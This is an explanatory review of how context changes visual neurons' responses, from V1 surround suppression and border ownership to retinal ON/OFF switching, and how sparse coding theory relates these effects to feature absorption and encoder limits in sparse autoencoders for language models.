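A more recent large-scale study complicates the idea that mismatch excites these cells. In *Pattern completion and disruption characterize contextual modulation in mouse visual cortex*, Jiakun Fu and colleagues (2023) trained neural networks to predict the responses of many mouse V1 cells. They used the networks to design the surrounds that should most increase or decrease each cell's response to its preferred pattern, then tested them on the real cells. Responses increased when the surround continued the central pattern, as natural images tend to, and decreased when it disrupted the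 pattern. With gratings, however, matching surrounds suppressed responses, as in earlier studies. So "match" and "mismatch" may be too coarse to describe what the surround does. Because the central pattern stayed the same, these tests show that the surround changes the strength of the response, but they can't show whether it also changes the preferred pattern.

### Figures and backgrounds

Lamme (1995) looked for an effect of context that depends on how a scene divides into objects. Spillmann, Dresp-Langley and Tseng describe the experiment in *Beyond the classical receptive field*. Awake monkeys viewed a patch of short lines on a background of similar lines. The patch stood out as a figure when the background lines ran in a different direction, and blended into the background when they ran in the same direction. The receptive field of the recorded V1 cell always lay entirely inside the patch,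 so the lines that drove the cell could be the same in both cases. The cell fired more when the patch was a figure.

The extra firing began 30 to 40 milliseconds after the response itself. Spillmann and colleagues take this delay as a hint of feedback from higher areas. In 1996 Zipser, Lamme and Schiller found similar effects for figures that differed from the background in colour, brightness or depth.

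This changes how strongly the cell responds, so its orientation label still applies. As with surround suppression, the firing rate alone becomes a less certain guide to orientation. The delay partly solves this problem, because the first few tens of milliseconds of the response depend on the lines in the receptive field, and the figure influences the response only later.

It is less certain whether the cells respond to figures as such. A cell would also respond more to a small patch of one orientation on a background of another than to a uniform texture, because the surround suppresses it less. This enhancement should fade towards the middle of a large figure, where the background is further away, while a figure signal should cover the whole figure. Rossi, Desimone and Ungerleider (2001) recorded from macaque V1 and found the enhancement mainly near the figure's boundary, which fits the suppression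 explanation better.

There is a little evidence from people. In *The Effects of Context and Attention on Spiking Activity in Human Early Visual Cortex*, Self, Peters and colleagues (2016) recorded from two fine wires at the border of visual areas V2 and V3 in a woman who had electrodes implanted as part of her treatment for epilepsy. Cells near the wires fired more when their receptive fields lay on a region that stood out from the background, and less when the surrounding orientation was uniform. Each wire picked up several cells at once, so the recordings can't show whether any single cell changed its preference.

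### Border ownership

Border ownership, in which a neuron's response to an edge depends on which side of the edge the object is on, is much more common beyond V1. Zhou, Friedman and von der Heydt (2000, *Coding of border ownership in monkey visual cortex*) measured it in awake monkeys by showing the same edge as part of different objects, for example as the right side of a dark square or the left side of a light one.

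| | Upper layers of V1 | V2 and V4 |
|---|---|---|
| Response depends on the side of the figure | 18% | More than 50% |
| Response depends on which side of the edge is lighter, but not on the side of the figure | 48% | About 20% |

In V2 and V4, the effect hardly depended on the size of the figure, up to the display's limit of 21 degrees. Most cells that were sensitive to which side of the edge the figure was on were also sensitive to which side was lighter.

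These cells kept their old meaning in that they still needed an edge in the receptive field. *Figure–ground organization and the emergence of proto-objects in the visual cortex* (von der Heydt, 2015), a review, describes a test of a V2 cell using the outline of a square cut into eight pieces, four sides and four corners. The experimenters placed one side in the receptive field and showed the other seven pieces in every combination. Nearly all the pieces on the cell's preferred side of this edge increased its response, and those on the other side reduced it. Without the edge in the receptive field, the same pieces produced no response.

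The label therefore needs to include the side the object is on, as in "an edge that belongs to something on the left". Cells differ in which side they prefer, and von der Heydt argues that each cell's preferred side is fixed. If so, the side of the object was always part of what activates the cell, and experiments with bars on plain backgrounds did not reveal it.

The longer label can be tested with other ways of showing depth. *Figure and Ground in the Visual Cortex* describes the use of stereoscopic displays, which give each eye a slightly different image so that one surface appears in front of another. Of 174 cells recorded in V2, 21% were selective both for which side of an edge an ordinary square was on and for which side of a stereoscopic edge was nearer. In 81% of these, the two preferences agreed, as one would expect if the label concerns objects in front of a background. For example,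 a cell that preferred squares on the left usually also preferred the nearer surface on the left.

Another test changes which side an edge seems to belong to. Von der Heydt describes an arrangement of two light and two dark squares that most people see as two crossed transparent bars. An edge that would belong to the square on its right if that square were alone now seems to belong to the bar on its left. The average signal of the cells reversed to match, and it reversed back when the experimenters rounded the corners, which makes people see four separate shapes again. The cells' preferred side need not have changed. If their label is "this edge belongs to the right", the reversal follows from the edge now belonging to the left. But individual cells varied a lot. Of 127 cells selective for the side of a plain square, only 30 showed a significant and appropriate preference with the transparent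 bars.

Models with fixed connections can produce such cells. In the model von der Heydt favours, hypothetical grouping cells add up signals from edges arranged roughly in a ring and send excitation back to the cells that responded to those edges. Each edge cell gets this feedback from grouping cells on one side only, so it responds more when an object is on that side. *Feed-Forward Segmentation of Figure-Ground and Assignment of Border-Ownership* presents a simpler model without feedback, in which each cell receives excitation from one side of the edge and inhibition from the other. In both models, a cell's response depends on an area of the scene much larger than its receptive field.

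Individual cells are less reliable than the models. Zhou and colleagues tested 42 selective cells with overlapping squares: 20 kept their preferred side, 21 showed no significant preference and one switched. Later recordings from 201 cells in V2 and V3 of two other macaques showed more switching. Slightly more than half of the cells were selective for the side of a single square. But with C-shaped figures and overlapping outlines, more cells significantly preferred the opposite side than kept the original one. No cell was significantly selective for the same side in every artificial display, and 40% were not in any of them. The experimenters had also chosen cells that looked promising, so a random sample might be less reliable still.

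Williford and von der Heydt (2016) report results between these two in *Figure-Ground Organization in Visual Cortex for Natural Scenes*. They recorded from 140 V2 cells and compared the effect of squares with the effect of context in photographs. Both effects were significant in 33 cells, 31 of which preferred the same side in both tests. This agreement is for averages over many photographs. They estimated that, of the 65 cells with a significant preference in photographs, 13 favoured the same side in more than 80% of scenes, and three in more than 90%. So "belongs to the left" can describe a V2 cell's average preference, but few cells favour one side consistently across individual scenes.

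The stronger effect is rare in V1, where only 6% of the cells that Zhu and colleagues recorded responded to the side of the square regardless of which side of the edge was lighter. In the other cells with border ownership, the effect depended on which side was lighter. The size of the effect varied continuously across cells, and the significant cells were at the extremes of that range rather than in a separate group. Most cells recorded along one path through the layers favoured the same side. The animals were anaesthetised, so these signals do not require attention to the object.

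### The influence of task and attention

In the experiments so far, the context was on the screen, so the whole image was in principle enough to work out the right label. The image is not enough when the task changes a cell's response. In *Perceptual Learning and Top-Down Influences in Primary Visual Cortex*, Li, Piëch and Gilbert (2004) trained monkeys to do two tasks with the same pattern of five short lines. One line lay in the receptive field, with a parallel line on either side of it and another line beyond each end. In one task the monkeys judged which of the parallel lines was closer to the middle one. In the other they judged whether the lines at the ends were displaced to the left or the right. Moving a pair of lines changed the responses of V1 cells more when the monkey was doing the task about that pair.

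McManus, Li and Gilbert (2011), in *Adaptive Shape Processing in Primary Visual Cortex*, searched for the contour that most excited each cell while a monkey looked for a particular shape. The best contour depended on which shape the monkey was looking for. This is closer to a true change of preference than any effect of the surround in the orientation experiments, because the cell responded most to a different contour from the same set. A longer label could still work if it mentioned the task, but nobody could write or apply that label from the image alone.

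Attention can also change a cell's response without altering its preference. In experiments that von der Heydt reviews, monkeys attended to one of two overlapping figures while the border between them lay in a cell's receptive field. A typical V2 cell fired more when the left figure owned the border. It also fired more when the monkey attended to the left figure, whichever figure owned the border. Across the population, attention and border ownership tended to favour the same side. The cell still prefers the left, but stronger firing could mean that the left figure is in front or that the monkey is attending to it.

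When several objects were on the screen, by contrast, border ownership signals appeared at all of them and were only slightly stronger at the attended one. Self and colleagues also found that attention affected their patient's cells, which fired more when she mentally traced a curve that passed through their receptive fields.

### Changes over days

A label that fits a cell today may not fit it in two weeks. Gilbert, Das and colleagues argued in *Spatial integration and cortical dynamics* (1995) that visual experience can alter the receptive field properties of adult V1 cells. In *Stability and Plasticity of Contextual Modulation in the Mouse Visual Cortex* (2017), Ranson followed individual cells in adult mice over 14 days, using a protein that glows when a cell is active. He measured the size of grating each cell preferred and how strongly larger gratings suppressed it.

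The 60 excitatory cells that responded strongly in both sessions kept much the same preferred size, with a correlation of 0.80 between sessions. The preferred size of the 48 that responded weakly in both sessions changed more, shrinking by 18 degrees on average, and their suppression increased. Random measurement error would have moved some preferences up and others down, so it alone is unlikely to explain the shrinkage. Ranson suspects that the strong gratings in the first session caused the change.

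Running is another kind of context. In each session, the activity of about 89% of the excitatory cells was significantly correlated with running. The strength of this correlation was fairly stable for each cell, and strength in the first session predicted strength in the second with a coefficient of 0.64.

### Retinal cells that switch between light and dark

The most drastic change of preference comes from the retina. Researchers have long sorted many retinal cells into ON cells, which fire when their part of the image gets brighter, and OFF cells, which fire when it gets darker. Goldin, Lefebvre and colleagues (2022), in *Context-dependent selectivity to natural images in the retina*, recorded from retinal ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve. They showed photographs with faint random patterns added and worked out which small changes made each cell fire more. The same cell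 could act as an ON cell with one photograph and as an OFF cell with another.

A cell can switch from ON to OFF while following a simple fixed rule, even though the switch looks like the complete loss of a label. Suppose that a cell fires in proportion to |x − m|, where x is the brightness in its receptive field and m is the brightness nearby. If x is 60 and m is 50, the cell's drive is 10, and raising x to 61 increases it to 11. If x is 40 and m is still 50, the drive is again 10, but raising x to 41 reduces it to 9. The cell responds to contrast in both cases, and it behaves as an ON cell when x is above m and as an OFF cell when x is below m.

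Goldin and colleagues explained their results similarly, with a model in which the cell combines ON and OFF pathways nonlinearly. They also found that the responses encoded contrast reliably across images, although the preference for light or dark changed.

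## Do measurements made with simple stimuli predict responses to natural images?

A label such as "vertical edge" implies a prediction about how a cell will respond to scenes it hasn't yet been shown. Most of the labels discussed so far came from experiments with bars and gratings, which animals rarely see outside a laboratory. If a label based on gratings also predicts the cell's responses to films and photographs, it describes a stable property of the cell. Otherwise, it may hold only for gratings.

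### Measuring how much a model explains

To test a description of how a cell responds, physiologists turn it into a model that computes a firing rate from an image. They fit the model's weights to the cell's responses to one class of stimuli, such as gratings, and then use the model to predict responses to another, such as films. For comparison, they fit a second copy of the model to responses to films. They test both copies on films left out of the fitting, because a model with many weights can fit random noise in its own data.

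A cell's response to the same film varies each time, so no model can predict it perfectly. The fair standard is the explainable variance, the part of the variation in firing that the stimulus causes. David and Gallant (2005), in *Predicting neuronal responses during natural vision*, applied this standard to 72 V1 cells in two awake macaques. They showed films that imitated what falls on a receptive field as an animal looks around a still scene. They fitted models to about 90% of the data, tested them on the rest, and scored them by ρ², the squared correlation between predicted and actual firing, which is the share of variance explained.

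Noise lowers this score in two ways. First, the "actual" firing is an average over a limited number of repeats, M, and still contains some noise. David and Gallant modelled the effect as

1/ρ² = 1/ρ²ₘₐₓ + A/M

where A reflects how much the cell's response varies between repeats. They measured ρ² with different numbers of repeats and extrapolated to the point where A/M vanishes, which gives ρ²ₘₐₓ. Second, a model fitted to limited data has slightly wrong weights, and they corrected for that with a similar extrapolation. In one cell, a model explained 10% of the variance in a single presentation. They estimated that it would explain 18% with unlimited repeats, and 25% with unlimited fitting data as well.

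David and Gallant compared two models. The first adds up the brightness at each point in and around the receptive field over the last 0.2 seconds, using positive and negative weights, much like Hubel and Wiesel's maps of simple cells. The second measures how much of each orientation and stripe width a frame contains, regardless of exactly where the stripes fall, which suits complex cells. On average, the first explained 13% of the total variance and the second 19%. In the 49 cells where they could correct for noise, the corrected figures were 21% and 40%. Even with a longer recording, the second model would not explain the remaining 60%. They suspected that much of it came from processes the models left out, such as the influence of the surround.

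### Gratings compared with films

David and Gallant fitted both models to films, so their 40% doesn't show how well a model fitted to gratings would predict responses to films. They had tested this in 2004 with William Vinje, using rapid random sequences of gratings, rapid sequences of natural images, and films that simulated natural vision. The sequences of natural images had the same timing as the gratings, which let them separate the effects of content and timing.

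Models predicted responses better when they were fitted and tested on the same class of stimuli than on different classes. Timing made a larger difference than content. Changing the content left the orientations and stripe widths that excited a cell much the same, but it changed the pattern of inhibition in complicated ways. A label like "vertical", which describes what excites the cell, would therefore mostly still apply to natural images, but a firing rate predicted from gratings would not, because it also depends on inhibition and timing.

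The period over which a cell sums motion can change with the stimulus. In anaesthetised macaques, experimenters recorded from cells in V1 and the motion area MT that prefer one direction of movement. They made a grating jump forwards or backwards at random every 10 milliseconds, and averaged the movements before each impulse to estimate how long the cell summed over. The cells summed over a longer period when the movement was slow, the stripes were narrow or the contrast was low. A standard motion model with fixed filters failed to reproduce these changes in the vast majority of cells. Single impulses also often carried more information about the movement when it was slow or the stripes were narrow, even though the cells fired very little, which complicates Barlow's idea that a high firing rate means high certainty.

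Other studies found closer agreement between results from simple and natural stimuli. Ringach and colleagues (2002) and Smyth and colleagues (2003) reported that receptive fields measured with natural images resembled those measured with simpler stimuli. Smyth's team showed anaesthetised ferrets photographs for a tenth of a second each. For the best-predicted simple cell, a linear model of the receptive field predicted the responses to 500 photographs with a correlation of 0.73, explaining about half the variance. Touryan and colleagues (2005) used natural images to map complex cells in cats, and the maps predicted the cells' preferred orientation for gratings with an average error of 3.6 degrees.

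Receptive fields can look alike and still predict different responses. Suppose two models of a cell both give vertical stripes a weight of 1, but the first gives horizontal stripes a weight of −0.1 and the second −0.6. If an experimenter shows one grating at a time, both models predict firing to vertical and silence to horizontal, because firing rates can't go below zero. For a photograph with equal amounts of both, the first model predicts a response of 0.9 and the second 0.4. Brief flashes of still photographs also leave out most of the timing that mattered in 2004, which may be another reason the results differ.

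Responses to gratings might show which neurons behave alike even where they don't predict how each neuron will respond to natural images. In *Encoding manifolds constructed from grating responses organize responses to natural scenes*, Dyballa, Field and colleagues arranged neurons on a kind of map so that those with similar responses over time lay close together. According to the title, maps built from responses to gratings also organised the responses to natural scenes.

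Measurements made with gratings confined to the receptive field also miss the effects of a natural surround. Vinje and Gallant (2000, *Sparse Coding and Decorrelation in Primary Visual Cortex During Natural Vision*) recorded from V1 in awake macaques during free viewing of natural scenes and under conditions that simulated it. Stimulating the surround made individual cells more selective, so that strong firing became rarer, and it made pairs of cells respond less alike. The surround strengthened some responses and weakened others, which dividing all of a cell's responses by one fixed number could not do. Pecka, Han and colleagues (2014, *Experience-Dependent Specialization of Receptive Field Surround for Selective Coding of Natural Scenes*) found that V1 cells need normal visual experience after the eyes open to develop this sensitivity to natural surrounds.

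### How much of V1 was understood in 2005

Bruno Olshausen and David Field estimated in 2005 that as much as 85% of what V1 does was still unexplained. They reasoned that electrodes tend to find the most active cells, so experiments may have missed up to 60% of the population. For the cells that experimenters did record, models typically explained 30 to 40% of the variance in responses to natural stimuli. Multiplying that by the 40% of cells sampled gives 12 to 16% explained, which leaves roughly 85% unexplained.

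The estimate is rough because it counts the missed cells as completely unexplained, although some of them may follow the same rules as the others. But the low share of variance explained was not controversial. In the same year, a group of vision researchers that included Olshausen and Gallant compared models at successive stages of the visual system. Standard models captured about 80% of the variance in retinal responses, but only about 35% of the explainable variance in V1. The figure for V4 was about 10%, based on preliminary data. The retinal figure came from random flicker instead of natural scenes, so it is not strictly comparable with the other two.

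Olshausen was more worried about the kind of errors the models made. In the LGN, the relay between the retina and V1, a linear model predicted nearly every burst of firing. Its errors were mostly in the size of the bursts, and a gain control could often correct them. In V1, models missed some bursts completely and predicted others that didn't occur. The group disagreed about whether to build models from natural images or only use the images for testing (discussed in a later section).

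### What deep networks add

Deep networks can learn combinations of image features that nobody specified in advance. *Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images* compares models that use features from a network already trained to recognise objects with networks trained directly on the recorded responses. Both kinds of model generally transferred well when trained on one type of image and tested on others. The second kind did worse overall when trained on only one type, because it had less data. These findings favour fixed descriptions more than the 2004 result did, but they don't test the changes in timing that caused most of the problems with films.

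A model can predict a cell's responses well overall but still be wrong about the strongest ones, which people usually rely on when they label a cell. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Attention-Based Contextual Modulation Improves Neural System Identification*, imaged about 600 V1 cells in two awake macaques, showing 34,000 photographs to one animal and 49,000 to the other. On average, fewer than 0.5% of the photographs drove a cell above half its maximum response. The team compared networks limited to the receptive field with networks that could also use the surround. The receptive field mattered most for predicting a cell's responses overall, but the networks needed the surround to predict the strongest ones. For one cell, a network without the surround had the higher correlation but was clearly worse at predicting the peak.

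### Describing neurons in words

Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, used deep networks to write and test descriptions of neurons in V1 and V4. Their procedure, published in May 2026, resembles EleutherAI's pipeline for labelling the features of a language model:

1. A network trained on macaque neurons' responses to natural images predicts how each neuron would respond to 1.2 million photographs.
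2. A language model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, reads detailed captions of the 15 photographs with the highest predicted responses and writes a short description of what drives the neuron. If the neuron is active enough at rest for suppression to show, the model also describes the 15 photographs with the lowest predicted responses.
3. Gemini turns each description into prompts, and an image generator makes new pictures from them.
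4. A computer search moves, resizes and rotates the pictures to find the strongest or weakest response that the network predicts.

The descriptions of V1 neurons were mostly about edges, stripe width and contrast, although the prompts contained no neuroscience. The descriptions of V4 neurons combined shape, colour and texture. For example, one V4 neuron responded to glossy, round, eye-like forms with a bright highlight.

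A description of what drives a neuron passed the main test if the best picture made from it produced a higher predicted response than 95% of natural photographs. A description of what suppresses a neuron passed if its best picture's predicted response was in the lowest 5%. Random photographs went through the same search as a control. The table shows the percentage of neurons that passed, with the percentage for random photographs in brackets.

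| Predicted response | V4 | V1 |
|---|---|---|
| In the highest 5% | 96.1% (8.8%) | 96.1% (8.1%) |
| In the highest 1% | 84.4% (0.0%) | 80.6% (0.7%) |
| In the lowest 5% | 97.6% (13.3%) | 56.6% (23.5%) |
| In the lowest 1% | 78.9% (0.0%) | 47.8% (4.0%) |

The gap between the descriptions and the random photographs is large, so the descriptions clearly carry information about what drives these neurons. But the test is lenient in some ways. It counts only the best picture, so a description can pass even if many pictures that fit it don't activate the neuron, or if it mentions just one of several things that do. Passing therefore shows that a picture fitting the description can activate the neuron, but not that the neuron's activity means the described thing is present. The search can also rotate the pictures, so a description of a V1 neuron might pass with a somewhat wrong angle, even though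 the angle is the main thing Hubel and Wiesel's labels specified.

The success rates also apply only to neurons whose responses the network could predict reasonably well. The team kept neurons for which the correlation between predicted and average actual responses was above 0.4, a threshold that corresponds to just 16% of the variance. That left 438 V1 neurons (84% of those recorded) and 205 V4 neurons (52%). The descriptions of what drives V4 neurons therefore passed for about half of the V4 neurons recorded.

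No animal saw the generated pictures. Lad and colleagues note that similar networks' predictions have done well in tests on real neurons, but they call a direct test an essential next step. They also warn that the caption writer, the image generator and the V4 network all learned from images much like the test photographs, so the success rates might not hold for other kinds of images. The 2004 comparison is a reason to take that warning seriously. A later section covers how well labels for language model features work on new kinds of text.

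The weak result for suppression in V1 has no settled explanation. Lad and colleagues suggest that a single description can't cover all the stimuli that suppress a V1 neuron, because a stimulus may fail to match the neuron's preferred orientation, stripe width or some other property. They also suggest that language and image models are imprecise about properties like exact orientation. Imprecision alone doesn't explain why suppression did worse. As they note, it should have a greater effect on pictures meant to excite a neuron, which have a narrower target, yet those pictures did as well in V1 as in V4. The first explanation fits better with the 2004 finding that what excites a V1 cell stays fairly stable across stimuli while the pattern of inhibition changes.

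## Can a fixed dictionary produce responses that depend on context?

In sparse coding, the theory behind sparse autoencoders, each V1 cell represents one element of a fixed dictionary, and the cells compete to describe the image. A cell's excitation depends on how well the image matches its element, and its inhibition depends on which other cells are active. Its response can therefore change with context even though the dictionary stays the same. So the theory suggests that what inhibits a V1 cell will vary across stimuli more than what excites it.

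### Sparse coding as competition

Sparse coding describes an image patch x as a sum of dictionary elements dᵢ, each multiplied by the activity aᵢ of one cell. The activities are the ones that minimise

E(a) = ½‖x − Σᵢ aᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σᵢ |aᵢ|

The first term penalises reconstruction error and the second penalises activity, as in the loss of an SAE. *Modeling Inhibitory Interneurons in Efficient Sensory Coding Models* (Zhu and Rozell, 2015) explains the formula in terms of probability. If images are sums of elements plus random noise, and strong activities are exponentially rarer than weak ones, the activities that minimise E are the most probable explanation of the image.

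A network can find these activities by competition. Each cell has an internal state uᵢ, comparable to a neuron's membrane potential, which changes over time:

τ duᵢ/dt = dᵢ·x − uᵢ − Σⱼ≠ᵢ (dᵢ·dⱼ) aⱼ

aᵢ = max(uᵢ − λ, 0)

Here τ sets how quickly a cell's state changes, and every element has length 1. The term dᵢ·x measures how well the image matches the cell's element. The sum is the influence of the other cells. An active cell inhibits cells whose elements overlap with its own and excites cells whose elements point in a partly opposite direction. A cell stays silent until its state exceeds λ.

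Suppose that an image has only two positions, and x lists the brightness at each. The dictionary has a short bar, s = (1, 0), which covers the first position, and a long bar, l = (1, 1)/√2, which covers both. With λ = 0.1, the network settles at these values:

| Image | Match with s | Match with l | Activity of s | Activity of l |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0 |
| (1, 0.5) | 1 | 1.06 | 0.44 | 0.65 |
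| (1, 1) | 1 | 1.41 | 0 | 1.31 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.61 |

The short bar matches the first three images equally well, but its cell goes from strongly active to silent. For the image (1, 1), the long-bar cell reaches 1.31 and inhibits the short-bar cell by 0.71 × 1.31 = 0.93. That leaves the short-bar cell's state at 0.07, below the threshold. The short-bar cell falls silent because the long-bar cell accounts better for the same input, an effect called explaining away.

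The second position meets the definition of a surround for the short-bar cell, because light there never activates the cell by itself but weakens its response to light at the first position. Whenever the cell is active, it adds the same pattern, (1, 0), to the description of the image, although someone recording from this cell alone might conclude that its meaning depends on context.

The activation condition does depend on context. It is roughly "a short bar that no other element explains better", so when the cell is silent, the first position could be dark or part of a long bar. Variable responses alone don't show that a cell's contribution to the code varies.

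### How well the model matches V1

In *Visual Nonclassical Receptive Field Effects Emerge from Sparse Coding*, Zhu and Rozell (2013) simulated physiologists' experiments to test whether this competition produces the effects measured in real cells. They learned a dictionary from natural images, with about four times as many elements as pixels, and measured the responses of 72 of the resulting model cells. They used the same model parameters for all the main experiments.

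The model reproduced many effects. Some cells responded less to long bars and large gratings, and preferred larger gratings at low contrast. Parallel surrounds suppressed responses more than surrounds at right angles did. A surround at right angles could increase the response when the central grating was slightly too large. The width of the orientation tuning curves hardly changed with contrast. A second grating laid across the first reduced the response.

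Zhu and Rozell used bars to trace where the suppression came from. As a bar grew beyond the receptive field, excitation levelled off but inhibition kept rising. Most of the inhibition came from cells whose receptive fields overlapped with the first cell's and lay along the same line. This fits the finding by Cavanaugh and colleagues that patches in line with the receptive field tend to suppress a cell's response most.

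Several effects went in the right direction but were too weak:

| Measure | V1 | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred size at low contrast, relative to high contrast | 2.3 (macaque) | 1.16 |
| Response with the most favourable surround, relative to no surround, at high contrast | 1.44 (macaque) | 1.15 |
| The same at low contrast | 1.71 (macaque) | 1.31 |
| Response with a second grating laid across a faint one, relative to the faint one alone | 0.11 (cat) | 0.59 |
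| The same for a high-contrast grating | 0.71 (cat) | 0.95 |

Zhu and Rozell suspect that part of the shortfall arises because the model's responses don't level off at high contrast, as they would with normalization. The competition in the two-position example is also subtractive. Once both cells are active, each additional unit of light at the second position lowers the short-bar cell's activity by the same amount. Cavanaugh and colleagues found modest evidence favouring division over subtraction.

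The fit also depends on stopping the network early. Zhu and Rozell ran it for about a thirtieth of a second of simulated time on each frame of a moving grating. When they let it settle fully, the surround completely silenced far too many cells. So if V1 uses sparse coding, it seems to only approximate the best description.

Cells in the model affect each other directly only if their receptive fields overlap, and the simulated patches were small. The study therefore didn't test effects from the far surround, or effects of figures and backgrounds. The model's only input is the image, so it also can't explain why a cell's preferred contour changes with the shape a monkey is looking for.

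One biological objection to the 2013 model is that the same cell excites some neighbours and inhibits others, which real neurons generally don't do. In their 2015 paper, Zhu and Rozell showed that a separate, smaller population of inhibitory cells can provide the inhibition without changing the code.

### Predictive coding and the statistics of images

In 1999, Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard proposed predictive coding as another explanation of surround effects. In their model, a higher visual area predicts the activity of a lower one, and some neurons in the lower area signal the error in that prediction. Contours in natural images usually continue, so the higher area predicts a long bar well and the error neurons fire little. A short bar ends where the higher area predicted it would continue, so the error is larger.

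In the two-position example, suppose that the higher area can represent only the long bar. For the image (1, 0), its best prediction is (0.43, 0.43), so the error at the first position is 0.57. For (1, 1), the prediction is (0.93, 0.93), and the error there falls to 0.07. As in sparse coding, light at the second position nearly eliminates a response to light at the first.

But in sparse coding the firing means that a short bar is part of the best description of the image, whereas in predictive coding it means that something at this position was not predicted. Surround suppression alone can't show which theory is right. Zhu and Rozell acknowledge that a later predictive coding model by Michael Spratling reproduces most of the same effects, and they suspect that the two approaches are related.

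In a third explanation, the purpose of divisive normalization is to make filter outputs less dependent on one another. When one oriented filter gives a large positive or negative output on a photograph, its neighbours tend to give large outputs too, partly because contrast changes gradually across a scene. In 2001, Odelia Schwartz and Eero Simoncelli showed that dividing each output by a weighted pool of its neighbours removes much of this dependence. The weights come from the statistics of natural images, so they don't have to be fitted to neurons.

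Coen-Cagli, Dayan and Schwartz (2012), in *Cortical Surround Interactions and Perceptual Salience via Natural Scene Statistics*, extended this idea to decide when the surround should affect the response. They treat each filter's output as a product, k = v × g, where v is roughly the contrast of the region, shared by neighbouring filters, and g is the strength of the local pattern. They assume that a V1 cell's firing represents g, which would be k/v if v were known. The model has to estimate v from the filters that share it, which leads to dividing k by their pooled activity.

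The surround is informative about v only if it shares v with the centre, as when both lie on the same texture. The model calculates the probability of this from the image, then averages its estimates of g with and without the surround, weighted by that probability. In the earlier example of normalization, the response to a vertical bar was 0.80 alone and 0.24 with the surround in the pool. With the same filters and the same rule, the average is 0.38 if the probability that they share v is 75%, and 0.66 if it is 25%.

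This flexible pool explains why the most suppressive surround tends to match the stimulus in the centre, which was hard to explain with a fixed pool. When Coen-Cagli and colleagues forced the model to always use the same surround pool, the effect disappeared. With the flexible pool, the model also reproduced the stronger suppression from patches in line with the receptive field and the growth of receptive fields at low contrast, which was about as large as in experiments.

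They compared the model with typical V1 behaviour rather than fitting it to individual cells. Its predictions also conflicted with some experiments, which found that a parallel surround suppresses responses at every contrast. The model predicted facilitation when a small, faint centre was separated from the surround by a large gap.

Jiakun Fu and colleagues found that, in mice, surrounds that continued a natural pattern increased responses. This is a problem for all three theories. In the simplest version of each, such surrounds should usually reduce responses, because they make the centre easier to explain, easier to predict or more likely to share its contrast with the surround.

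### What an SAE's encoder leaves out

An SAE also has a fixed dictionary, but its encoder computes each feature's activity in one step from a weighted sum, without inhibition between features. Training can build some competition into the weights. For the short bar, the weights (1, −1) and an offset of −0.1 give the correct values, 0.9 for the image (1, 0) and 0 for (1, 1). The negative weight replaces inhibition from the long-bar cell.

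This trick can fail when there are more features than dimensions, as in superposition. The first section gave an example with three feature directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If an encoder should output the first feature's full strength whether that feature occurs alone or with one of the others, then adding the second or third feature must not change the weighted sum. The list of weights must therefore be at right angles to both of their directions. In two dimensions, only a list of zeros meets this condition, and an encoder with those weights gives the same output for every input.

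Competition between the features solves this problem. When the second and third features are both present at strength 1, the network described above settles at 0.8 for each and 0 for the first. Simple projection gave only 0.5 for each. The remaining shortfall comes from the penalty on activity and shrinks as λ decreases.

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved a general version of this result. If there are more features than dimensions, and two or more features can be active at once, no one-step encoder of the usual kind can recover every sparse combination, even when a slower method could. They call the shortfall the amortisation gap because training does the work of inference once, for all later inputs.

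The theorem covers every possible combination of features, so an encoder could still do well on the combinations that are common in text. More complex encoders found more interpretable features in GPT-2, which is some evidence that the gap matters in practice. But a more complex encoder doesn't guarantee success. As *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) points out, training must also find good weights for it.

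### Feature absorption

Even with perfect inference, a feature can be inactive on an input that fits its label. Suppose the first number in x now represents "this word starts with S" and the second represents "this word is *short*". The second property never occurs without the first, so the only inputs are (1, 0) and (1, 1). A dictionary with one element for each property needs a total activity of 2 to rebuild (1, 1). The combined element l needs only 1.41, so the penalty on activity favours l. The feature for words starting with S is then inactive on the word "short", for the same reason that the short-bar cell is inactive when the image contains a long bar.

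Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this effect feature absorption. They first trained an SAE on artificial data made from four known features. When the four occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them perfectly. When one feature occurred only with another, the SAE's feature for the more general one stopped responding whenever the more specific one was present, and the specific feature's decoder direction contained both.

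They then found a real case in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. One feature seemed to mean "starts with S" and responded to most such words, but not to "short". Another feature, for the word "short", was active instead. The "short" feature's direction contained only about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the first feature's did, but the "short" feature was about five times as active, so it contributed about the same amount.

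To check which feature the language model depended on, they removed each feature's activity in turn and measured how strongly the model favoured the correct first letter. Removing the "short" feature had by far the largest effect. Once they took the "starts with S" direction out of that feature, removing the feature had little effect. The information was still in the code, but someone watching only the feature labelled "starts with S" would have missed it.

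Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones, and changing an SAE's size or sparsity didn't eliminate it.

### Choosing features one at a time

One response was to let the encoder take several steps. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, built an SAE around an older method called matching pursuit. The encoder picks the element that best matches the input, subtracts that element's contribution, and repeats the process on what is left. For the image (1, 1), it picks the long bar first. Subtracting the long bar leaves nothing, so the short bar is not picked.

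Each step subtracts the chosen element's contribution, so the next element can represent only what remains. In principle, this lets "starts with S" and "short" be active together. Costa and colleagues tested this on 20 artificial concepts, including three general ones, each with three more specific versions. Two standard SAEs absorbed the general concepts into the specific ones. A third, designed for hierarchies, avoided absorption but distorted the relations between concepts at the same level. Matching pursuit recovered both kinds of structure as long as concepts at the same level didn't overlap too much.

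Matching pursuit is greedy, meaning it takes the best single step without looking ahead. An exact description of the image (1, 0.5) uses 0.71 of the long bar and 0.5 of the short one. Matching pursuit starts by taking 1.06 of the long bar, which is too much, so later steps have to correct the excess. Costa and colleagues didn't present the method as a better SAE in general, and their main tests on real networks used vision models and models that combine images with text.

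### What an optimal dictionary must satisfy

In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) analyzed the case where the encoder is perfect. In an optimal code, each feature's activity equals its match with the input minus inhibition from overlapping features, apart from scaling and a constant offset. Zhu and Rozell's network model of V1 has the same competition between features. A standard encoder can do without this competition if all the feature directions are at right angles, but then there can't be more features than dimensions.

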